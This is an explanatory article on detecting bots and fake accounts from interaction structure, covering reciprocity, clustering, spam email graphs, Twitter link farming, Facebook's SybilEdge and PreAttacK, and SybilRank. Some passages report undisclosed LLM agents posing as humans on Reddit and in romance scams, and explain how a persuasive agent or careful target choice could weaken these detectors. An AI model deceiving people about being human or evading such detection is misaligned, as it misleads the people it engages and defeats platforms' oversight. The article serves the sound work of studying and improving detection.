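# Detecting Non-Human Participants from the Structure of Their Interactions

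## What interaction structure is and what a detector has to decide

A bot is an account whose posts, replies or follows come from software rather than a person, and bot detection is the attempt to tell bots from people. Some detectors analyze what an account writes, while others ignore the text and use interaction structure, which is the record of who acted on whom or what, and when. E-mail providers, social networks and academics have used both approaches for about twenty years against spam, fake followers and covert political campaigns. The structural approach has become more important since large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to produce text that passes for human writing.

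### Six accounts on a forum

A hypothetical forum has six accounts, and these are all the replies posted in one day. Ana replies to Ben at 9:00, and Ben replies to Ana at 9:07. Cara replies to Ana at 9:12, and Ana replies to Cara at 9:40. Ben replies to Cara at 11:25 and gets no reply. Promo replies to Ana at 12:00, to Dan at 12:10 and to Eve at 12:20, and gets no reply from anyone.

Interaction structure is a directed graph with time stamps. The nodes are accounts, and each reply is a link from the account that acted to its target. The record is a list of triples (u, v, t), each meaning that u acted on v at time t, and it contains none of the text that the accounts wrote. *Representing Higher-Order Networks* (2026) uses this definition, and *Temporal Networks* (2011) uses nearly the same one.

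An account's out-degree is the number of links that leave it, and its in-degree is the number that arrive. Clustering measures whether an account's neighbours also deal with one another. For an account with k neighbours and l links among them, Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues define clustering in *Characterization of complex networks* as 2l / (k(k − 1)), ignoring the direction of links. Ana's three neighbours (Ben, Cara and Promo) form three pairs. Only Ben and Cara are linked, so her clustering is 1/3.

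| Account | Out-degree | In-degree | Own links returned | Clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Promo | 3 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Reciprocity, r, is the share of directed links that are returned. Four of the forum's eight links are returned, so r = 4/8 = 0.5. In *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, Garlaschelli and Loffredo warn that r means little alone, because many links in a dense graph are returned by chance. Six accounts allow 6 × 5 = 30 links and 8 exist, so a random graph of the same density would have a reciprocity of about 0.27. Their corrected measure is ρ = (r − a) / (1 − a), where a is the density. It is 0 when returned links are as common as chance predicts and 1 when every link is returned. For the forum, ρ is 0.32. Without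 Promo, r rises to 0.8 and ρ to 0.73. For comparison, Garlaschelli and Loffredo measured a ρ of 0.19 for the messages in a university e-mail network.

None of this proves that Promo is non-human. A newcomer who greets three strangers and gets no answer would produce the same row in the table. The time stamps add a little evidence, since both gaps between Promo's replies are ten minutes, but that could easily be a coincidence. The choice of link also matters. A Facebook friendship exists only once both sides agree, so a graph of friendships always has a reciprocity of 1, and anyone looking for one-sided contact has to look at friend requests instead.

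### Three questions behind the word "bot"

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, complain that researchers use "bot", "social bot" and "automated account" more or less interchangeably. This usage blurs three questions whose answers can easily differ: whether software runs an account, whether one person or organisation secretly controls many accounts (each called a Sybil), and whether accounts are acting together, whoever runs them.

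| Case | Automated? | One operator, many accounts? | Acting together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared news bot | Yes | No | No |
| Paid human troll farm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person who delegates posting to an LLM agent | Largely | No | No |
| Strangers reacting to the same event | No | No | Only in appearance |
| Dormant botnet | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

A declared news bot posts a newspaper's headlines under the newspaper's name and deceives nobody. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) excludes such accounts from what it calls strategic misrepresentation because their automation is open. A troll farm pays staff to post from invented personas. A perfect detector of automation would correctly flag none of its accounts, because people run them.

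The newest and most awkward case is the person who uses an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions such as posting, replying or following. Someone who hands her own account to an agent has a single account and coordinates with nobody. She may also approve some of the agent's drafts and rewrite others. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that people edit model output and mix it with their own writing. Even the question of whether her account is automated therefore has no clear yes-or-no answer.

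Malkamäki and colleagues observe that posts converge on a topic after a news event without anyone organising them, which can look like coordination. They also describe a botnet whose accounts posted random quotations from *Star Wars*. Its number of posts and position in the network looked natural, and a botnet of that kind can escape a platform's notice for years. It wasn't promoting anything, though its operator could have used it to do so at any time.

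Platforms usually want to remove coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that act together while hiding who controls them, whether people or programs run them. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) describes such behaviour as typically involving a mix of authentic, fake and duplicated accounts. So a campaign may contain many accounts that would pass any test for being human. Evidence on one of the three questions is also poor evidence on the others. An exact ten-minute rhythm that lasted all week would be good evidence that software runs Promo, but no evidence about who owns it.

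### Why researchers turned from text to structure

Early bots could be recognized by their templated writing, but this stopped working. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes how a new family of spambots got past Twitter, human readers and every tool available up to 2017. All of these judged accounts mostly one at a time, and the spambots looked normal individually.

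Structure appealed partly because an operator writes every word that a bot posts but not other people's replies to it, and so does not control the whole record. Accounts that each look plausible can also look too much like one another. This reasoning assumes, as Malkamäki and colleagues note, that genuine users show some individuality in what they do and when. Structure also matters because some manipulation cannot be detected from the text. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) gives the example of astroturfing, the faking of a grassroots movement, in which each opinion may be one that somebody could sincerely hold and only the appearance of many independent supporters is false.

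Fluent language models then weakened the text signal much further. Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on eleven controversial topics and ran detectors on them. Under ideal conditions, where the classifier was trained on output from the model it had to detect, accuracy was 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 71.6% for a version the researchers had privately fine-tuned on real tweets. GPTZero, a commercial detector without that training, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Human readers were 61% accurate on the ordinary model and 54% on the fine-tuned one.

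Seeing a whole conversation does not help readers much either. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit discussion next to an artificial one and asked which was human. Participants chose correctly 61% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when Meta's Llama 3 70B had written the artificial discussion. Longer threads were not significantly easier to judge.

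However, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models imitating users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and its classifier still identified the machine replies with 70–80% accuracy after the researchers had tuned them to look human. Emotional tone distinguished the models' replies from human ones better than grammar did. But most of the models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, and the classifier had again trained on text from the models under test. A platform facing an unknown operator with a private model is closer to GPTZero's position. Text still seems to carry some signal, but nobody should rely on it alone.

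*CSC* (2026), a detector design, starts from the premise that fluent language can hide automation while the graph, the profile or a mismatch between them still exposes it. This premise needs testing, because an LLM agent can choose whom to answer and when, as well as what to write. Structure can in principle be imitated just as language can, but the two differ in how much effort it takes to imitate them and how far the imitation depends on the cooperation of real people.

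### Where the labels come from

To test a detector, researchers need accounts they already know to be human or non-human. They can get these accounts in four main ways, each of which biases the test.

The easiest way to label accounts is to collect them, wait some months, and count as bots the ones the platform has suspended. This measures a detector's agreement with the platform's own system. If the platform missed a bot, the bot counts as a person, and a detector that correctly flags it is marked wrong. People the platform banned for abuse are also counted as bots.

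Takedown lists are better documented. Platforms have published sets of accounts that they attributed to a particular campaign, such as the one run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. These labels indicate common control, and the accounts may be run by people or by programs. The lists cover only campaigns that were caught. They also include no comparison group, so the researcher has to choose one. If the researcher chooses casual users, almost any feature will separate them from full-time political posters.

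In human annotation, people look at accounts and decide which are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil list clues that lay annotators probably rely on, such as digits in the handle, a missing profile picture, many retweets and opposing political views. A detector that computes those same features will score well by reproducing the annotators' guesses. Gallwitz and Kreil trace much of the training data for Botometer, for years the standard bot detector for Twitter, to such labels and to old spam accounts that nobody had shown to be automated. The results on human readers above suggest that human labels have become worse since.

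Finally, researchers can plant accounts. If they run the bots themselves, the labels are certain, but the bots behave as researchers imagine bots behave. Dawkins and colleagues concede this about their own posts, and explain that real AI-written posts are hard to collect because researchers would first have to distinguish them from human-written ones, which is the problem under study. Decoy accounts that wait for spammers to make contact avoid that difficulty, but they catch only operators who approach strangers.

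*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that splitting data randomly into training and test sets inflates benchmark scores. Accounts from one campaign can end up in both sets, so the detector is tested on near-copies of what it has already seen. The paper proposes training on older data and testing on newer data, or training on one platform and testing on another.

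### What the scores mean

A detector that sorts accounts into bots and people can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Write TP for bots it flags, FN for bots it misses, FP for people it flags and TN for people it leaves alone. Then:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged accounts that really are bots.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bots that the detector catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of people whom it wrongly flags.

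Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring that choice. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random bot above a random genuine account. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

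In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Katyal (2026) studied 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots according to manual review. A classifier that used only account history (age, follower counts, profile completeness and handle format) reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text. When Katyal rewrote the bots' tweets to match human use of links, hashtags and capitals, the text classifier's performance fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's did not change.

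That last result was inevitable because the history classifier doesn't take the tweets' text as input. The 0.977 is also somewhat suspect because 46% of the people in this sample had Twitter's verified badge and 1% of the bots did, so part of the task was telling public figures from everyone else. The labels also came from reviewing the same profiles that supplied many of the features.

The larger problem is the base rate, the share of accounts that are bots. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are bots, and a detector catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 bots and 49,500 of the 990,000 people. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is 9,500 / 59,000, or about 16%.

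Katyal's history classifier gives a similar result. Its precision was 93% and its recall 89%, which on that corpus implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. At those rates, its precision would be about 15% on a platform with 1% bots. AUC would not reveal this drop, because it does not depend on the proportion of bots. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate the effect with twenty cases. When positives fall from ten to five, and recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 while accuracy does not change. Accuracy is the least useful measure when bots are rare. *Unsupervised Social Bot Detection via Structural Information Theory* (2024) uses it on the ground that its data are roughly balanced, which is reasonable there, but with 1% bots a detector that flags nobody is 99% accurate.

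Reaching even 50% precision in the worked example would require a false-positive rate below 1%. Detectors in use have had far higher rates. Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on accounts of people known to be human, and in April 2018 it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 that had dropped to 0.4%, possibly because the politicians' accounts had been added to the training data as examples of humans. In tests from the same month, Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates.

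Errors this large make any count of bots unreliable. An earlier study used Botometer to estimate that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in 2019 and got 51.8% with the same threshold and 67% with the more usual one. They then checked 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no social bots. Hand inspection is again human annotation, and a good enough bot would pass it, but that hardly justifies trusting an estimate that changes so much with the threshold. Their underlying objection is that setting the threshold well requires already knowing how common bots are.

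A second signal greatly improves precision if its errors are independent of the first's. If the 59,000 flagged accounts go through another test with the same error rates, 9,025 bots and 2,475 people remain flagged, a precision of 78%. If both tests misclassify the same people, the second clears almost none of them. Two measures of unanswered contact, for example, would both flag shy newcomers.

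## Unanswered contacts in e-mail, on Twitter and on Facebook

Nobody answered Promo, the forum account that wrote to three strangers, and none of the three dealt with one another. Most people write mainly to people they know, who tend to answer and often know each other through the same job, family or school. A mass sender writes to a list of strangers, who have no reason to answer and mostly do not know one another. Low reciprocity and low clustering are therefore far from independent, since both result from writing to strangers.

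### Spam and the graph of an inbox

The forum table gave the share of each account's own links that came back. Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Comparative Graph Theoretical Characterization of Networks of Spam and Legitimate Email*, call this share communication reciprocity and write it, for a sender x, as

CR(x) = |OS(x) ∩ IS(x)| / |OS(x)|

where OS(x) is the set of addresses x writes to and IS(x) is the set of addresses that write to x. Gomes and colleagues computed it from six weeks of mail logs at a Brazilian university department in late 2004, covering 615,102 messages. Recipients almost never answered spam, except where the spammer had forged a real person's address. Average clustering was 0.16 for legitimate senders and 0.08 for spammers. The labels came from SpamAssassin, a filter that relies largely on keywords. No single graph measure separated the two groups cleanly.

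Boykin and Roychowdhury (2004), in *Personal Email Networks*, got a much sharper split from much less data. (The journal version of 2005 has the title "Leveraging social networks to fight spam".) They used only the messages in one person's inbox. An inbox doesn't show what its owner sent, so clustering had to do all the work. The procedure had four steps:

1. Read the header of every message and create a node for each address in the "From", "To" and "Cc" fields.
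2. Link each sender to the other recipients of the message.
3. Delete the inbox owner's own addresses, so that the graph falls apart into separate components.
4. Compute the average clustering of each component.

Friends form triangles in such a graph. If Ana copies Ben on a message to the owner, Ben later copies Cara, and Cara copies Ana, all three are linked. Spammers don't write to one another, and neither do the strangers on their lists, so every link joins a spammer to a recipient. A graph of that kind cannot contain a triangle, so its clustering is 0.

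One author's mailbox of 5,486 messages contained a component of 266 addresses with a clustering coefficient of 0.67, all tied to legitimate mail. The largest component had 3,560 addresses and a clustering coefficient of 0, and contained only spam. It grew so large because spammers worked through alphabetical lists, so the same addresses alphabetically close to the owner's were repeatedly co-recipients, which linked messages from unrelated senders.

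Boykin and Roychowdhury blacklisted addresses if their component's clustering was below 0.01 and whitelisted them if it was above 0.1. They left a component undecided if it was too small (a minimum of 10 to 20 addresses worked well) or if one address dominated it. Clustering between the two thresholds suggested that a spam component had joined a group of friends by chance, and the algorithm then cut the links between them. This happened only once in three years of one author's mail.

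| Mailbox | Legitimate mail recognised | Spam recognised | Left undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First user, six weeks | 331 of 613 | 1,664 of 4,505 | 3,123 of 5,118 |
| Second user, five weeks | 68 of 297 | 3,001 of 4,114 | 1,342 of 4,411 |
| Both | 44% | 54% | 47% |

The algorithm put no message on the wrong list, but it was tested on only two mailboxes, and for the second user the whitelist covered under a quarter of the legitimate mail. It left half the mail unclassified, which is a sensible way around the base-rate problem. Boykin and Roychowdhury wanted to use the classified half to train a text filter, which would then classify the rest.

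Clustering thresholds do not transfer between datasets, because the number of triangles an observer sees depends heavily on whose mail the observer can see. *Analyzing the Social Structure and Dynamics of E-mail and Spam* (2010) measured a week of mail on an internet backbone and found a clustering coefficient of 0.00995 for legitimate mail and 0.00119 for delivered spam. Legitimate mail scored about eight times higher, but Boykin and Roychowdhury's cutoff of 0.01 would have classified both as spam.

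The whitelist is also harder to defeat than the blacklist. Boykin and Roychowdhury concede that spam addressed to one recipient at a time leaves no component to measure, so spammers can evade the blacklist with almost no effort. The whitelist still works, because a sender can only get onto it by learning who the owner's friends are.

### Twitter users who followed spammers back

Following someone back on Twitter took one click, less effort than answering an e-mail, and many people did it out of courtesy or ambition. Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network*, measured how much this helped spammers. They used an August 2009 snapshot of Twitter's 55 million accounts and checked in February 2011 which ones Twitter had since suspended. Of the 379,340 suspended accounts, 41,352 had posted at least one blacklisted link, and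 these served as the known spammers.

The spammers had followed more than 15 million accounts, over a quarter of the network. Fewer than 8% of those accounts followed any of the spammers back, so most of the contact went unanswered. Still, the median spammer had 35 followers, compared with 7 for the median random user. Of the accounts that followed spammers, 82% had been followed by a spammer first.

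Ghosh and colleagues found that 100,000 accounts, most of them genuine and popular, supplied 60% of all links to spammers. They had expected the returned links to come from ordinary users with few followers and from other fake accounts. About 71% of the 100,000 accounts had more than 1,000 followers, compared with under 0.3% of random users. Barack Obama's campaign account and Britney Spears's were among them. Three volunteers examined 100 of the accounts that still existed in 2011 and unanimously judged 86 to be real. Ghosh and colleagues call such users social capitalists, people who follow back almost anyone to enlarge their own audience.

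The 100,000 users had returned 80% of the spammers' links on average. To test this, the researchers opened a new account with an empty profile and two tweets, and followed 500 of these users. Within three days, 65 (13%) had followed back. The short wait may explain the gap. Part of it may also be an artefact, because the researchers had picked the 100,000 for having linked to many spammers. Even so, these 65 followers were enough to lift the account into the top 9% of Twitter by PageRank, a measure of influence that gives more weight to links from well-linked accounts.

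A returned link therefore means little unless we know who returned it. Ghosh and colleagues proposed Collusionrank, which penalises users who follow spammers back. It gives known spammers a negative score, and every account then takes on a share of the negative scores of the accounts it follows. On PageRank alone, more than 40% of the spammers ranked in the top fifth of all users. When the researchers added Collusionrank, with only 600 known spammers as input, 94% of the spammers fell to the bottom tenth. The social capitalists dropped too, which is tolerable in a search ranking, the intended use. But a platform that banned accounts based on this score would also ban politicians and marketers.

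### Friend requests on Facebook

Facebook had data on who answered each contact. In 2019, about 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake accounts that had passed the checks at registration. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) presents SybilEdge, an algorithm designed to detect these accounts in their first week, before they have enough friendships for methods that spread trust along friendship links.

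On the Chinese network Renren, earlier researchers had found that people accepted about 20% of fake accounts' requests and 80% of genuine users' requests. On Facebook, however, the share of rejected requests was not enough to identify fakes. Its AUC was generally below 0.7 because many fakes were rarely or never rejected. But recipients differed widely in ways the averages did not show. More than a third of users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept requests from one kind of sender, fake or genuine, as from the other. Relative to how many requests each kind sent, 65% of users were at least 1.5 times as likely to be targeted by one kind as by the other.

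SybilEdge combines both differences with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds that the sender is fake = π / (1 − π) × ∏ⱼ (rⱼˢ / rⱼᴮ) × (Aⱼˢ / Aⱼᴮ)

Here π is the share of fakes among new accounts. The product runs over every recipient j of a request. The first ratio compares how likely a fake (S) and a genuine sender (B) are to pick j. The second compares how likely j's actual response is when the sender is fake and when the sender is genuine.

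Suppose that 5% of new accounts are fake and that one of them sends three requests.

| Recipient | Fakes pick this person | Accepts fakes / genuine senders | Response | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan | 2 times as readily | 90% / 90% | Accepts | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Eve | 1.5 times as readily | 20% / 80% | Rejects | 1.5 × 4 = 6 |
| Ben | Equally readily | 50% / 50% | Rejects | 1 × 1 = 1 |

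The factors multiply to 12, which raises the probability that the sender is fake from 5% to 39%. Dan's acceptance does not change the probability, because he accepts everyone. SybilEdge neutralises the Facebook equivalent of a social capitalist in this way. If Eve had accepted, her factor would have been 1.5 × 0.25 and the probability would have been about 4% instead of 39%.

Many people have received only a few requests from known fakes, so SybilEdge pulls each person's two estimated acceptance rates towards that person's overall rate. If Eve accepts 75% of requests overall and has rejected the only request she received from a known fake, the raw estimate of her rate for fakes is 0. With a confidence weight of 10, it becomes (0 + 10 × 0.75) / (1 + 10), or 68%, and her next rejection is only weak evidence that the sender is fake. SybilEdge adjusts its estimates of who picks whom in the same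 way.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests across all of Facebook and tested it on accounts that joined in the following week. AUC rose with the number of requests an account had sent and levelled off at 0.91 above 15 requests. A version that used only the responses to requests reached 0.80. In a separate test on one country with about a million users, SybilEdge exceeded 0.91 for accounts with more than 10 requests. The best trust-spreading method never exceeded 0.77, and did no better than chance for accounts with more than 45 requests, because the most active fake accounts had befriended many people who accept requests from everyone.

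The labels came from Facebook's own classifiers. When the researchers reviewed the people SybilEdge had wrongly flagged among accounts with more than 15 requests, they found that many had pestered strangers with requests. They consider these desirable catches. That is reasonable for a platform trying to reduce nuisance, but they are mistakes if the goal is to detect whether software runs an account.

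Three years later, Facebook's researchers stopped using responses to friend requests. In *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*, Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023) point out that a detector that relies on accepted requests can work only after fakes have made the friendships it should prevent. New fakes that eventually befriended a real user sent a median of 16 requests before a real user accepted one. Their algorithm, PreAttacK, uses only who sends requests to whom. It assumes that new fakes choose recipients in proportion to the number of requests those recipients have already received from fakes, and that new genuine users do the same with requests from genuine users. It also checks whether the accounts that send requests to a new account have tended to approach fakes or real people.

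| Evidence used | Requests observed | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of requests rejected | Various | Generally below 0.7 |
| SybilEdge, responses only | More than 15 sent | 0.80 |
| SybilEdge, targets and responses | More than 15 sent | 0.91 |
| PreAttacK, targets only | 2 sent | Above 0.75 |
| PreAttacK, targets only | About 25 sent | About 0.85 |
| PreAttacK, targets and incoming requests | 20 sent or received | About 0.9 |

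The two algorithms ran on different weeks of data, so small differences between their results mean little. But PreAttacK distinguished fake accounts from real ones better with two unanswered requests than the simple count did with a full record of rejections. The useful information was in which particular people the fakes approached. A version of PreAttacK that used only whether each recipient was fake or real did little better than guessing on the requests an account sent.

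### What changes when the sender can converse

Some operators could always get replies by paying for the labor of holding conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance scams that rely on trafficked or coerced workers, who keep up dozens of conversations at once. In its experiment, participants trusted an LLM agent more than human operators, and 46% complied with the agent's request, compared with 18% for the humans. A low reply rate was in effect a sign that an operator had not paid for this labor, which LLMs can now do cheaply. However, the participants had joined a study and were not deciding whether to answer an unsolicited message.

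The largest body of evidence from a live platform concerns an account that everyone knows to be a machine. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads on X in which the chatbot Grok took part between March and October 2025. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than people's posts. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok lacks a social identity and writes too neutrally. It may also be because people often ask Grok to settle a question, after which no further reply is needed. Grok's posts still averaged 2.55 replies, far more than spam received, compared with 4.48 for people's posts. Communication reciprocity would not detect Grok, because an account that mostly answers people who have addressed it scores close to 1.

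There is less evidence on agents that start the contact. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an agent that posted comments under YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere". Some comments got no response and others set off real debates. The agent admitted to being an AI, which probably put some people off; one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Undisclosed agents have done better. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that covert LLM accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView each collected between 6 and 12 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds. A detector would need to know how often strangers answer or follow an undisclosed agent compared with a similar human newcomer, but none of these works measures this.

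People often go unanswered too. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 221 students took part in nine online discussions over four days. In the discussions without AI, 63% of participants received no reply. When AI agents joined, that share fell to 27% or 21%, depending on the type of agent. A detector that flagged unanswered accounts would have flagged most of the humans in the discussions without AI. In the discussions with agents, it would have had less evidence to use, because agents that answer everybody will also answer bots.

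For these reasons, a raw reply rate is now a poor signal, and weighting the replies, as the SybilEdge formula does, only partly fixes this. Suppose an LLM agent writes so plausibly that Eve accepts it as readily as she would a person. Because she has usually rejected fakes in the past, her acceptance counts as strong evidence that the agent is human, and the estimated probability that it is fake falls to 4%, below the initial 5%. Choosing Dan and Eve as targets would by itself have raised the estimate to 14%. Retraining would eventually make Eve's acceptance rates for fakes and real people converge, so her response would no longer affect the estimate, but Facebook would first have to identify the agents by some other means.

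Breuer and colleagues, who designed SybilEdge, noted that relying on responses alone makes the algorithm harder to fool, since a fake account cannot then look genuine by approaching people whom fakes usually leave alone. In simulations where fakes chose their targets in several different ways, SybilEdge still classified accounts almost perfectly after about 20 requests. But the simulated recipients accepted and rejected fakes at the rates observed on Facebook, so the simulations did not test a persuasive agent, which would change those rates.

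The choice of targets looks like a more durable signal because it depends on what the operator wants. Someone running a scam or a campaign needs receptive people, and other operators have usually found them already. Breuer and colleagues argue that fake accounts would probably meet more refusals if they approached only people whom no other fakes contact. These accounts would also have to limit their requests, since each one that Facebook later traces to a fake makes further requests to the same person stronger evidence that the sender is fake. By 2023 the researchers had seen no sign of operators adapting to PreAttacK.

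PreAttacK needs a long record of labelled fake accounts, which a platform has but an outside researcher usually doesn't. It provides little evidence about an operator whose targets no earlier fake account has pursued. An LLM agent that only joins public discussions may never send the friend requests that the method analyses. The Facebook data also predate agents that can read a profile and decide for themselves whom to approach, so target choice has not been tested against these agents, which have done the most to weaken reply rate as a signal.

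## Fake accounts in the friendship graphs of Tuenti and Renren

Unlike PreAttacK, an older family of methods needs only the friendship graph and a few accounts verified as genuine. These methods look for Sybils, the many accounts of one operator, and work the same way whether software or people run the accounts. An operator can create any number of fakes and make them friends with one another, but a friendship with a genuine user requires that user's consent. Researchers call a friendship between a fake and a genuine user an attack edge. If attack edges are scarce, only a few links connect even a huge number of fakes to everyone else, and an algorithm can look for that bottleneck.

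### From SybilGuard to SybilRank

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) introduced the idea in *SybilGuard*, a protocol for peer-to-peer networks, where no company sees the whole graph and users must decide for themselves whom to accept. The protocol traces one long path from friend to friend starting at the user, and another starting at the newcomer. The user accepts the newcomer if the paths cross. Every path that reaches an account over a given link leaves over the same next link. Paths from fake accounts that enter the genuine part of the network over the same attack edge therefore all follow the same route through it.

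On a simulated network of a million users, this held the operator to about 2,000 accepted fakes per attack edge, and the limit failed above roughly 15,000 attack edges. Two years later, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced the number to about 10 with *SybilLimit*, whose limit holds up to about 100,000 attack edges. SybilLimit replaces the long path with many short ones and compares only the last link of each. If a graph has m links and two users each hold √m of them at random, the chance that they share at least one is

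1 − (1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 63%

If each has twice as many links, the chance is about 98%. A short path that starts at a fake account usually ends on a link between two fake accounts, which paths from a genuine user rarely reach.

Both protocols treated a link as real-life trust between two people. A friendship on a social network can mean much less, and this difference caused most of the later problems.

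SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues presented in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), is for a company that sees the whole graph. It works in four steps:

1. Employees check some accounts, and those they find genuine receive equal shares of a fixed amount of trust.
2. Every account repeatedly divides all its trust equally among its friends and collects a share from each of them.
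3. The algorithm stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by the account's number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

In symbols, the trust of account v after round i is

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u)

where the sum runs over v's friends u, and deg(u) is the number of friends u has.

If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account would end up with the same trust per friend and the ranking would be worthless. SybilRank stops early because trust spreads quickly among genuine users but only slowly through the bottleneck. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends because accounts with more links collect more trust. Without that division, a fake could rank higher by having many fake friends. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, extra links among fakes helped the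 fakes in EigenTrust, an earlier ranking that does not divide, and hurt them in SybilRank.

### Trust in a network of six accounts

In a small invented network, the genuine accounts A, B and C are all friends with one another, and so are the fakes X, Y and Z. C has accepted a friend request from X, and their friendship is the only attack edge. All the trust starts at A. Since log₂ 6 is about 2.6, the algorithm runs for three rounds.

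| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, per friend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

Trust first reaches the fakes in the second round, when C passes a third of its half to X. After three rounds, the lowest-scoring genuine account has three times the score of any fake.

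Now suppose B accepts Y and A accepts Z. Each of the six accounts then has three friends. After three rounds, Z, a fake, ranks first with a score of 0.086, followed by B and C at 0.074, X and Y at 0.037, and A, the only account that somebody had checked, at 0.025.

Adding two attack edges made the ranking useless, though a network this small exaggerates the effect because the scores swing from round to round. After a fourth round, Z would be last, but X and Y would outrank B and C. In the original network, a fourth round would still leave all three fakes at the bottom.

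### What the guarantee promises

The method assumes that attack edges are few and that genuine users are well connected enough for a random walk (a path that moves to a random friend at each step) to reach any part of the genuine network quickly, wherever it starts. Graph theorists call a network fast mixing if this takes about log n steps.

Cao and colleagues state that at most on the order of g × log n fakes outrank genuine users when the g attack edges are placed at random. Roughly, this is because genuine users all have about the same trust per friend, t, once trust has evened out among them. Each attack edge therefore carries about t to the fakes in every round, so after log n rounds the fakes hold at most g × t × log n. A fake needs at least t to match a genuine user, so no more than about g × log n fakes can do so, however many are created.

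The limit is only useful if the fakes greatly outnumber the attack edges. At SybilLimit's figure of ten accepted fakes per attack edge, an operator with 10,000 fakes and 100 attack edges can get at most 1,000 fakes accepted. With 1,000 attack edges, all 10,000 could be accepted. The limit therefore gives no protection once there is one attack edge for every ten fakes.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day. Fourteen employees reviewed them, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a snapshot of the network from August 2011, with 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They first divided the network into communities with a standard algorithm, inspected about 100 accounts in the large communities, and assigned the initial trust to those that passed.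 They also cut links from accounts with extremely many friends, some of which were carefully maintained fakes, and excluded very new accounts because genuine newcomers also have few friends.

| Position, counted from the bottom | Share of fakes |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest 2,000, all inspected | 100% |
| Lowest 50,000, sampled | Almost 100% |
| Lowest 200,000, sampled | About 90% |
| Above the lowest 200,000, sampled | Falls to about 50%, then about 10% |

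At the speed Tuenti's staff worked, reviewing the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts would take about 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours. Because the other 20,000 accounts would belong to genuine people, Cao and colleagues intended the ranking as a queue for human reviewers and advised against automatic suspension.

These figures all measure precision. Cao and colleagues also estimated how many fakes SybilRank had missed, but a confidentiality agreement prevented them from publishing the number. They attribute the steep drop in precision above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts to fakes that had befriended many genuine users and so ranked higher. Of the lowest-ranked 50,000 accounts, 80% had no more than ten friends. SybilRank was very good at finding low-effort fakes, but the deployment provides little evidence of how well it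 found the others.

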